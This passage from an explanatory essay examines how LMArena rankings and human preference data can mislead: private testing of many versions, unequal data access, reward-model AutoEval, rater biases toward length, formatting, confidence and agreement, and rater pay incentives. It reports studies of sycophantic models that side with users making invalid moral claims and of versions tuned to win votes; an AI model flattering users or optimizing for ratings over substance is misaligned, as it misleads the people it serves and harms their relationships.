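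In the second experiment they entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates on internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlap slightly too, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the versions were equal. This is moderate evidence of a real difference, but it comes from only one pair. If other labs' final candidates differ as much, private testing could raise a lab's score by considerably more than 11 points, and most of the gain would remain however many new votes were added.

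LMArena regards this kind of gain as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. That's reasonable if voters' preferences match what the model's eventual users need, but a lab might make a version just for the vote. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

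### Who gets the data

Private tests also give developers prompts from real people. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Entering more versions brings in more prompts, and Singh and colleagues collected more than three times as many with three private versions as with one.

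Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9%. The two figures for open models differ mostly because they count different models. The 8.9% excludes models whose developers publish only the weights, such as Llama, which Singh and colleagues estimated had received another 29.7%. Adding the two categories gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

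The disparity between individual developers remains. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while no model from Reka, a small startup, ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is sensible for a free website, but it also gives the most data to developers who are already ahead.

To see whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. As the share of Arena data rose, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. The improvement did not extend to MMLU, a general knowledge test, on which the copies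 scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena pointed out that no humans voted in this experiment and that ArenaHard is a fixed test. The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase in win rate on that test, not a prediction for Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but a match across many existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena prompts will gain as much with human voters. Some gain on Arena is still believable, because about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A lab with one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's test.

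Singh and colleagues' last complaint was about retired models. Arena had officially listed 47 models as retired, but they found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retirement can affect the rankings because the mix of prompts changes. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, they retired one model just before the second kind became common, and the final order of all four changed. Arena's reweighting can correct for a model appearing too rarely, but it can't supply votes on new prompts for a model that no longer appears.

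### What Arena has changed

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them. In September 2025 it also began labeling a score "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. The threshold proposed in the response to Singh and colleagues was 2,000 new votes, and it applied only to models from batches of more than ten. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

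How well this works depends on what Arena does with the old votes, which its rules don't specify. If it pools them with the new ones, the error shrinks slowly. For example, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would be rated 20 points too high after 1,200 votes. Its pooled score would still be about 7.5 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and reducing the error to 2 points would take 10,800. Scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release would remove this bias at once, but the confidence interval would be wider in the first days.

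Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every private version and to limit how many a developer could test at once, suggesting three. These two reforms would do most to expose selection, but Arena's April 2026 rules include neither. Under these rules, up to 80% of contests can include an unreleased model, and Arena shares conversation data from private tests with the developers.

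Arena has a financial reason to keep private testing popular. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives labs and other companies detailed results from its voters. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organizations it works with, and said the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $30 million a year in December 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rate had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, Arena raised $200 million from investors who valued it at $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

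Arena therefore earns much of its money from companies it ranks. None of this is evidence that it raises its customers' scores, and doing so crudely would carry some risk of discovery, because Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data. A more realistic concern is that paying customers can try more versions before choosing one to enter in the public ranking. The investment researcher Sacra describes labs using the paid service to test unreleased checkpoints on the same platform that produces that ranking. A lab that can afford many such tests can learn in advance which of its versions Arena's voters prefer. Capping the number of private versions would restrict a service that Arena sells.

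### When a reward model casts the votes

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its visitors' past votes. AutoEval then scores a new model in four steps:

1. It takes real prompts from recent contests, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
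3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.73 for the new answer and 0.27 for its opponent.
4. Arena adds these votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

To check the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the one from human votes at more than 0.98. A high correlation is easy to achieve when some of the models are far apart, so a second test on more than 40 models is more useful. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Arena gave no accuracy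 for smaller gaps, and noted that human votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either.

The small gaps matter most to a lab with several similar candidates. Arena nevertheless suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. This would save a great deal of voting, but it would also change the source of the winner's curse. Much of the error in human votes is random and shrinks as votes accumulate. But if a reward model consistently overrates confident answers, for example, running more prompts won't correct the error. The larger the pool, the more likely the winner is to be a version that benefits from such a bias.

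The reported accuracy doesn't cover that situation. Arena tested AutoEval on models that developers had already decided to release, and most of those developers probably couldn't have used its score to select versions. If the lab collects enough human votes on the shortlisted versions and doesn't simply confirm AutoEval's favorite, the votes would expose many of the reward model's mistakes, but not those it learned from the voters themselves.

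## What do raters reward besides quality?

If people tend to favor long answers, a version that writes at greater length will gain votes whether or not its content has improved.

How much this matters depends on why people chose the longer answer. A rater makes an error when they prefer an answer because they believe something false about it. For example, someone might pick a fluent explanation of a medicine without noticing that it gives the wrong dose, and they would change their vote if they learned the right one. A rater who prefers bullet points to paragraphs is expressing a taste, and learning more facts wouldn't change their vote. Giving raters more time and better reference material can reduce errors but won't change their tastes.

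### Length

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people put questions to chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The paper compares answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each one, its position on the screen and 11 other features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any feature. Relevance to the prompt came second at 3.69 points. The best and worst answers to a prompt typically differed by 52 points, so length would have changed which answer won mostly when the scores were otherwise close.

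PRISM's answers were short, with a median of 57 words, but raters also favor longer answers in newer data. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking based on the choices of chat application users, who occasionally see two answers and choose between them. When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%. Leaving out ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 210 rating points. That overstates the effect of length itself, because better models may also write more.

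A longer answer with the same density of facts contains more information, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake. When PRISM participants rated their favorite answers on several qualities, they tended to consider longer ones more factual, but they rated answers with more names and numbers per hundred words as hardly more factual. This suggests that people treat length as a sign of factual content without checking how much the text contains.

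Some of the preference for longer answers is clearly taste. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation would give length almost no weight. Participants who asked for brevity were a minority. The researchers' search of written feedback found that 7% of participants had asked for a shorter answer at least once and 24% for a longer or more detailed one, though it missed many indirect requests.

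Replacing human raters with an AI judge may strengthen the bias toward long answers. In a test on long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) counted 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice. In 248 of them, or 59%, GPT-4o picked a long answer over a concise one that people preferred. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added a statistical correction for length to an automated benchmark, which brought the benchmark's results closer to Arena's. Arena's voters reward length too, so the benchmark's AI judge had probably been rewarding it more than they do.

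### Formatting

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives features from the data, whereas most studies of rater preferences start with a list of features that the researchers suspect matter. Movva and colleagues converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using, on average, about four of 32 possible features. A language model named each feature, for example "uses emojis", and the researchers estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred at equal length.

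They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features accounted for about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about raters' preferences.

On Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

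Accidental differences in formatting can also affect a model's ranking. Scale AI found that o3 and o4-mini did not format their answers consistently when accessed through OpenAI's API. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

*From Lists to Emojis* warns that models can exploit a bias toward lists, links, bold text and emojis to climb public rankings. But when Chen, Chiang and colleagues analyzed Arena's votes in April 2025 for *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they found that the number of emojis had almost no effect once they accounted for tone and other aspects of style.

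### How Arena adjusts for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Arena began to separate style from content. The method adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model. On the chess scale, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sB − sA − g × z)/400))

Here z is the difference in one feature, such as length, and g is how many points one unit of z is worth. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). The calculation then rescales z so that one unit is one standard deviation. With several features, the formula has a separate term for each.

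Arena estimates g and the models' scores together from all the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever models wrote them, the fit attributes that advantage to length, so each model's score reflects only the part of its results that length doesn't explain.

The first version covered length and three kinds of formatting. Converted to points, one standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 points, compared with 5 for lists, 4 for headings and 3 for bold type. The adjustment moved several models a long way up or down the ranking:

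| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini ranked level with much larger models partly because of how they presented their answers. Adjusting for formatting alone moved some models further in the rankings than adjusting for length alone, even though formatting itself had a small effect. Long answers usually contain more lists and headings, so adjusting for formatting also removes some of the effect of length.

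Style still mattered in later data. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated that an extra standard deviation of length was worth about 41 points on Arena, almost the same as before. In September Scale AI adjusted its ranking for length, formatting and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Users had slightly favored answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a delay suggested more careful thought.

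These adjustments can also remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers may be better, for example when a reasoning question needs a step-by-step explanation. The same value of g also applies to every kind of request, but in PRISM, length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. Arena found that style had different effects in its ranking of search models, and in August 2025 it stopped adjusting that ranking by default while it investigated.

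Style biases the comparison when a developer wants to know whether a model's content has improved, but it is part of the product when the developer wants to know which answers people prefer. Suppose a new version leads the old one by 40 points, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and adjusting for length removes the entire lead. Users may still be right to prefer the new version, but the developer could probably have pleased them as much by telling the old one to write more. Repeating the comparison with that instruction would test this better than a regression, because it changes the length of the answers without changing the model.

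### Confidence

An experienced reader can easily see that an answer is too long, but may not notice that a confident one is wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a 2024 finding by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that raters gave better marks to answers with factual errors than to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Anyone fluent in the language can spot bad grammar, but to spot a wrong date, a rater has to know the right one or look it up.

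*Style Over Substance* proposes scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This significantly improved the assessments made by AI judges, especially of factual accuracy, but not those made by crowdworkers, probably because focusing on accuracy doesn't help people who don't know the answer. They need to look it up, or the developer needs raters who already know the subject.

Raters' preference for confident answers varies between datasets. Movva and colleagues examined HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made for its early assistant. The win rate was 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and 7 points higher for answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. In data from Reddit, it was 8 points higher for definite, unqualified answers. In PRISM, where many conversations were about contentious subjects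 such as abortion, it was 8 points lower for answers that asserted a definite opinion, but 14 points lower for answers that declined to express any opinion.

Raters have good reason to vote against evasive answers to questions that can be answered. But those votes do harm if they train a model never to answer "I don't know."

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether raters reward answers that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the human-preference dataset HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Changing a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive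 features, but raters also rewarded truthful answers. In a separate test, people generally preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it, but not always.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such agreement affects people who ask for advice. In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict, in the place of someone most human readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with those readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

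Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But talking with it live left them more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined conflicts, participants were 28% less willing to do so.

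Each participant dealt with only one kind of answer, so these experiments don't show which kind people would choose if they saw both. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on that from existing comparisons. Researchers at Meta used a language model to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit approval. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. In a check of 299 examples, it matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

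They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the winner agreed less than the loser from the share in which it agreed more. A positive gap means that raters leaned toward agreement:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
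| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often appears where agreement is appropriate. This is evidence against the simple theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery.

The preference for agreement looks weak partly because both answers often agreed with the user equally, as they did in 52% of comparisons on Arena. When the answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. The figure is almost the same for HH-RLHF but under 53% for Community Alignment. A version that agrees more often could therefore gain noticeably on the first two datasets, though some of the gain would come from agreeing with people who were right.

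The average also hides the situation that Cheng and colleagues studied, in which a user makes an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter and most needs someone to disagree. On Arena, these claims have the largest gap in the table. The researchers required only 100 comparisons in each category. With that few, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, which would still leave the gap well above zero. Arena's voters see both answers, so being able to compare them doesn't reliably stop people from preferring the flattering one.

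Higher stakes had no consistent effect. On Arena, the gap grew from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The raters' different roles may explain some of the variation. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, Anthropic's crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were asked to imagine that the request was theirs, and Community Alignment recruited its raters for a study of differences in values.

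Careful reading would correct only part of this preference for sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. A participant could read attentively and still not know what was missing. Others may have preferred the model because they wanted comfort and it gave them that, though this preference can lead them to lose a friend.

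Raters can't fully explain sycophancy in released models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained models already deferred to claims in a prompt, while the tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected arose mostly in post-training.

### Warmth

A cheerful tone wins votes on Arena, but most of its apparent advantage may come from other qualities of the answer. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After they accounted for the model, length and formatting, a one-standard-deviation increase in very positive tone added only about 5 points. Also adjusting for tone still lowered Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

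Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of contests. The researchers suspect that these were often replies to people who had jokingly asked the model to insult them, so the rude answer followed instructions better.

The preferred tone also varies with the setting. Arena voters strongly favored informality, but in PRISM it was the most disliked of the features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Community Alignment's annotators preferred, by 12 points, optimistic answers that left out criticism, but Reddit users favored a critical stance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena voters did not appear to favor polite answers, unlike raters in the two other datasets it examined. A developer can't assume that a tone popular on a public voting site will suit people asking about a bereavement or a legal dispute.

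### Refusals

Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate on Arena by 31 percentage points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. Users have good reason to vote against needless refusals, but when the researchers read the comparisons with the strongest refusals, they found that the model had usually been right to decline. Its opponent had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

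HH-RLHF shows the opposite pattern, with crowdworkers giving a 14-point penalty to answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. In PRISM, refusal language and disclaimers had a smaller effect, lowering ratings by 2.14 points on the 100-point scale for each standard deviation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusals did little to distinguish chosen from rejected answers in the data it studied. Arena voters' strong dislike of refusals therefore seems to reflect who they are and what they ask for, more than a general human aversion to refusals.

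To see how much these votes affected the ranking, Movva and colleagues reversed the outcome of comparisons in which voters had chosen harmful content over a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The new ranking reflects the researchers' view of what should have won, so it no longer measures what voters prefer. But it shows that a model's position can depend heavily on how it handles a small class of requests.

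When a voter asks for something harmful and chooses the model that supplies it, the vote accurately reflects what they wanted, so asking voters to take more care wouldn't change it. But the choice is more than a matter of taste, because someone else may suffer the harm.

### How to tell error from taste

A developer can look for mistaken votes by giving raters information they lacked and asking them to vote again. If raters switch after learning that a confident answer contains a false claim, their first vote was a mistake. If they still prefer the longer of two answers after learning that both are equally accurate, they probably just like longer answers.

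Asking raters what they value is less informative. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that participants who cared more about a quality did not, on average, give measurably more weight to the textual feature meant to represent it. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. People's stated values thus match their impressions of an answer fairly well, but length and formatting help create those impressions. Someone who values accuracy can still reward a long answer because its length makes it seem accurate.

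Consistent differences between raters are a better sign of taste. Community Alignment's annotators differed most over whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. Most favored lists, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Neither group is mistaken, and collecting more votes would only confirm which group is larger.

Some votes may reflect preferences formed on the spot rather than errors or settled tastes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this can happen when two answers have different strengths and raters choose based on whichever quality they happen to notice. If they have to choose, the data will contain a preference they never really had. The paper recommends letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty. It also warns that raters under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, so an apparent taste for length or formatting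 may partly reflect haste.

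## What do raters stand to gain, and how does it affect their work?

Raters who hurry judge by what they notice at a glance, and whether they hurry depends partly on their incentives. A paid annotator may lose money by reading closely, while voters and users usually get nothing extra for it. An employee may want a particular version to win.

### Voters, users and employees

Visitors to Arena get free access to leading models, and they learn which models they have been talking to only after they vote. One vote among thousands barely moves the ranking, and someone who mainly wants to see the names can click on either answer. Arena's filter for arbitrary votes won't catch a visitor who skims and picks the better-looking answer.

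People who click thumbs up or thumbs down in a chatbot get no reward, but they have little reason to guess, since not clicking is easier. The drawback is that few users click. Side-by-side comparisons, however, appear without the user asking for them, so someone who wants to get on with a task may pick whichever answer is nearer the mouse pointer.

Employees have more at stake, because a tester whose own team built a candidate has a reason to want it released. This is an inference from their position, and some employees still raise concerns, as OpenAI's testers did about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A company can reduce the risk of bias by hiding which version wrote which answer and by asking people from other teams to judge.

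### When guessing pays better than reading

Paid annotation is what economists call a hidden-effort problem. The company wants careful judgment but sees only the click.

Suppose a company pays $1 per comparison. Reading both answers properly takes six minutes, and a quick guess takes one. To check the raters, one comparison in ten is a gold question, for which the better answer is already known. Careful raters fail 10% of these. Quick guessers fail only 35%, because a glance is often enough to spot the worse answer.

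With no penalty for failing, careful work earns $10 an hour and guessing earns $60. Now suppose that the company deducts F dollars for each failure. A careful rater fails a gold question on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all comparisons, and a guesser on 3.5%. Their earnings per minute are

careful: (1 − 0.01F) / 6

quick: 1 − 0.035F

These are equal when F is $25. The table gives hourly earnings at several penalties, and adds two other raters who complicate the picture.

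| Rater | No penalty | $10 | $25 | $28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, fails 10% of gold questions | $10.00 | $9.00 | $7.50 | $7.20 |
| Quick guesser, fails 35% | $60.00 | $39.00 | $7.50 | $1.20 |
| Careful but with unusual tastes, fails 35% | $10.00 | $6.50 | $1.25 | $0.20 |
| Asks a chatbot, takes 1 minute, fails 10% | $60.00 | $54.00 | $45.00 | $43.20 |

A $25 penalty is harsh because it cancels the pay for 25 comparisons, and honest mistakes cost even careful raters a quarter of their income. Raising the pay per comparison doesn't help, because guessers collect the higher pay too. At $2 per comparison, the penalty has to reach $50 before careful work pays as well as guessing. Making 20% of comparisons gold questions would halve the necessary penalty, but the company would spend a fifth of its budget on answers it already had.

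A bonus for each gold question passed would increase the incentive to guess, because a guesser works so fast that they pass more than four times as many gold questions per minute as a careful rater. The bonus has to depend on the share passed in a fixed amount of work. Suppose each rater gets 400 comparisons, including 40 gold questions, and earns a bonus for getting at least 32 of the 40 right. A careful rater has a 98% chance of earning the bonus, and a guesser has a 3% chance. But guessing saves about 33 hours. If the rater could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, that time is worth about $500, and the bonus has to be about $525 to make careful work the better choice. The company could keep a careful rater's average pay at about $15 an hour by lowering the price per comparison to 21 cents, but most of the rater's income would then depend on one test.

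Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, although a rater can still guess after one minute of a six-minute comparison and spend the other five on their phone. The reward returns if the company limits the paid time for each comparison. Suppose the company pays $15 an hour but counts only three minutes per comparison. A careful rater who takes six minutes earns 75 cents, or $7.50 an hour, and can double that rate by reading half as much.

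### Gold questions about taste

Gold questions work best when one answer is clearly wrong, for example because the company has planted a false date in it. Questions about tone, or about how much detail is enough, have no such clear answer. The third rater in the table reads every answer closely but disagrees with the company's key on 35% of gold questions. With a $25 penalty, this person earns $1.25 an hour. They would earn more by guessing, and still more by working out which answers the company prefers and choosing those.

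A minority of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists. If the official answer to a gold question is the one with bullet points, many of that minority could easily fail it, however carefully they read.

One solution is to use only test questions on which nearly everyone agrees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did this in a study of subjective text labeling. Agreement between annotators was low to medium overall, but on the four test questions for one set of texts, 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had chosen the same label. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes, but it makes the test easier. A rater can pass by reading just enough to catch the obvious cases, so passing is weak evidence of how carefully they judge close calls, which will be common when they compare two versions of the same model.

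### Measuring care without an answer key

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many checks a company needs when there is no right answer. In their model, a rater judges some comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The company wants to distinguish, for example, a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time.

The usual way to check a rater's work is to have an expert repeat some of the comparisons. This is less effective when careful people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people, including experts, would prefer the first answer in every pair. A fully careful rater would agree with the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A rater who is careful on 80% of comparisons and guesses on the rest would agree 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 50% = 56.4% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 7,500 checks. If 95% of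 careful people preferred the first answer, about 150 checks would be enough.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the fewest checks that any method of this kind could need, even if the expert knew exactly how the population's preferences divided. The minimum was between 100 and 500 per rater on three of four real preference datasets, and far lower on the fourth, in which most preferences were clear. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week and is checked weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. As Liu and colleagues point out, a company that can afford that many expert judgments could simply use the experts as raters.

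One proposal is to show raters some comparisons twice and count how often they give the same answer. This tests whether a rater's tastes are stable, whatever those tastes are. If a careful rater repeats their choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on only 80% of comparisons will repeat it 86% of the time, and about 90 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two apart.

This method is better at catching random guessing. It won't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is perfectly consistent, and such shortcuts are surely more common than random guessing. It can also penalize honest people who have no clear preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.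 If inconsistency were only random noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less. So a consistency filter can change which answers win as well as how precisely the company measures them.

Liu and colleagues then asked how to base pay on such a check. They compared a fixed bonus for passing with linear pay, which rises steadily with the rater's score, and measured both against an ideal in which the company can see effort directly. With n checks, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and to 1/n under linear pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under linear pay. A bonus mainly motivates raters near the passing mark, because someone comfortably above it gains little by being more careful. These theorems assume that raters understand the pay rule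 and respond to it rationally.

Companies can't easily use either check on ordinary users, who write their own prompts and won't answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from models of known unequal quality. If attentive people choose the stronger model a share μ of the time, a user's chance of choosing it is

0.5 + care × (μ − 0.5)

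where care runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. With μ at 74%, an attentive user should pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a random clicker in about 25.

To test the idea, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to generate the attentive users' choices. They trained one model on all the choices and another after dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. When μ was 74%, dropping those users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 60% to 64%. When the two models were equally good, the win rate stayed at 59%.

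Two versions competing for release are often nearly equal, so the votes that decide a release are the least useful for telling who was paying attention. A developer could instead judge users by their earlier choices between clearly unequal models, but it would have to show them some answers it knows to be worse. Someone who reads closely and likes the weaker model's short answers would also look exactly like someone who isn't reading, a problem that tests with simulated users can't reveal.

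### Why agreement can hide shared errors

Many companies check raters against one another or against their own staff. When OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, it applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Such checks are reasonable if a company wants raters to apply its standard, but it can't then treat their votes as an independent sample of what people like.

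Agreement is also a poor test of accuracy when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose a fluent answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine and 80% of raters miss it. A rater who catches the error will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 20% of the time, and one who misses it will agree 80% of the time. If pay depends on agreement, the company will reward the raters who missed the error. It probably won't notice, because raters in this example agree with each other 68% of the time, not far below the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors on ordinary comparisons.

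Raters who know about such a check have a reason to click what they expect others to click. This differs from misreporting to change which version wins, but either way the vote no longer records what the rater thinks.

Raters may share errors because they share working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who spend long periods rating distressing material under strain may come to favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. If 20% of judgments came from people in that state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer, that answer would gain 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points overall. An even contest would become 53 to 47, a lead of about 21 rating points.

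Collecting more votes from the same workforce won't remove the shift, and may not even measure it very precisely. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree won't help, since they would be drifting together.

This is an untested proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose those numbers for illustration and have no data from preference raters. The evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling. The most direct of their five predictions is that raters should come to like unconditional reassurance more as they spend more time on distressing content. Only companies with records of individual raters can check that. Stable ratings over time, after accounting for changes in prompts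 and instructions, would count against the idea. Their planned pilot study would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it couldn't show that working conditions caused anything.

### What annotators report about their work

Reporting and worker studies give some idea of how real jobs compare with the invented one. The most detailed recent survey of American data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers and contractors) and TechEquity (an advocacy group). They surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week.

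Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some limits also affected pay. A worker at the contractor Telus described getting five minutes to review a video that could last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that on some projects a task expired at its maximum time and paid nothing. In both cases, hourly or task-based pay ends up rewarding speed.

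The penalties can be much larger than $25. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. At the median wage and hours, a week's unpaid suspension costs a worker $435. Losing that much should be a strong reason to work carefully, but only if careful work reduces the risk of suspension. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and some workers said nobody told them why the company had rejected their work or suspended them. A rater who can't tell what leads to a suspension can't rely on closer reading to avoid one, and may reasonably concentrate on the timer, the one thing they can see. Unclear standards are also a problem for the pay schemes that Liu and colleagues analyze, which assume that raters know the rules.

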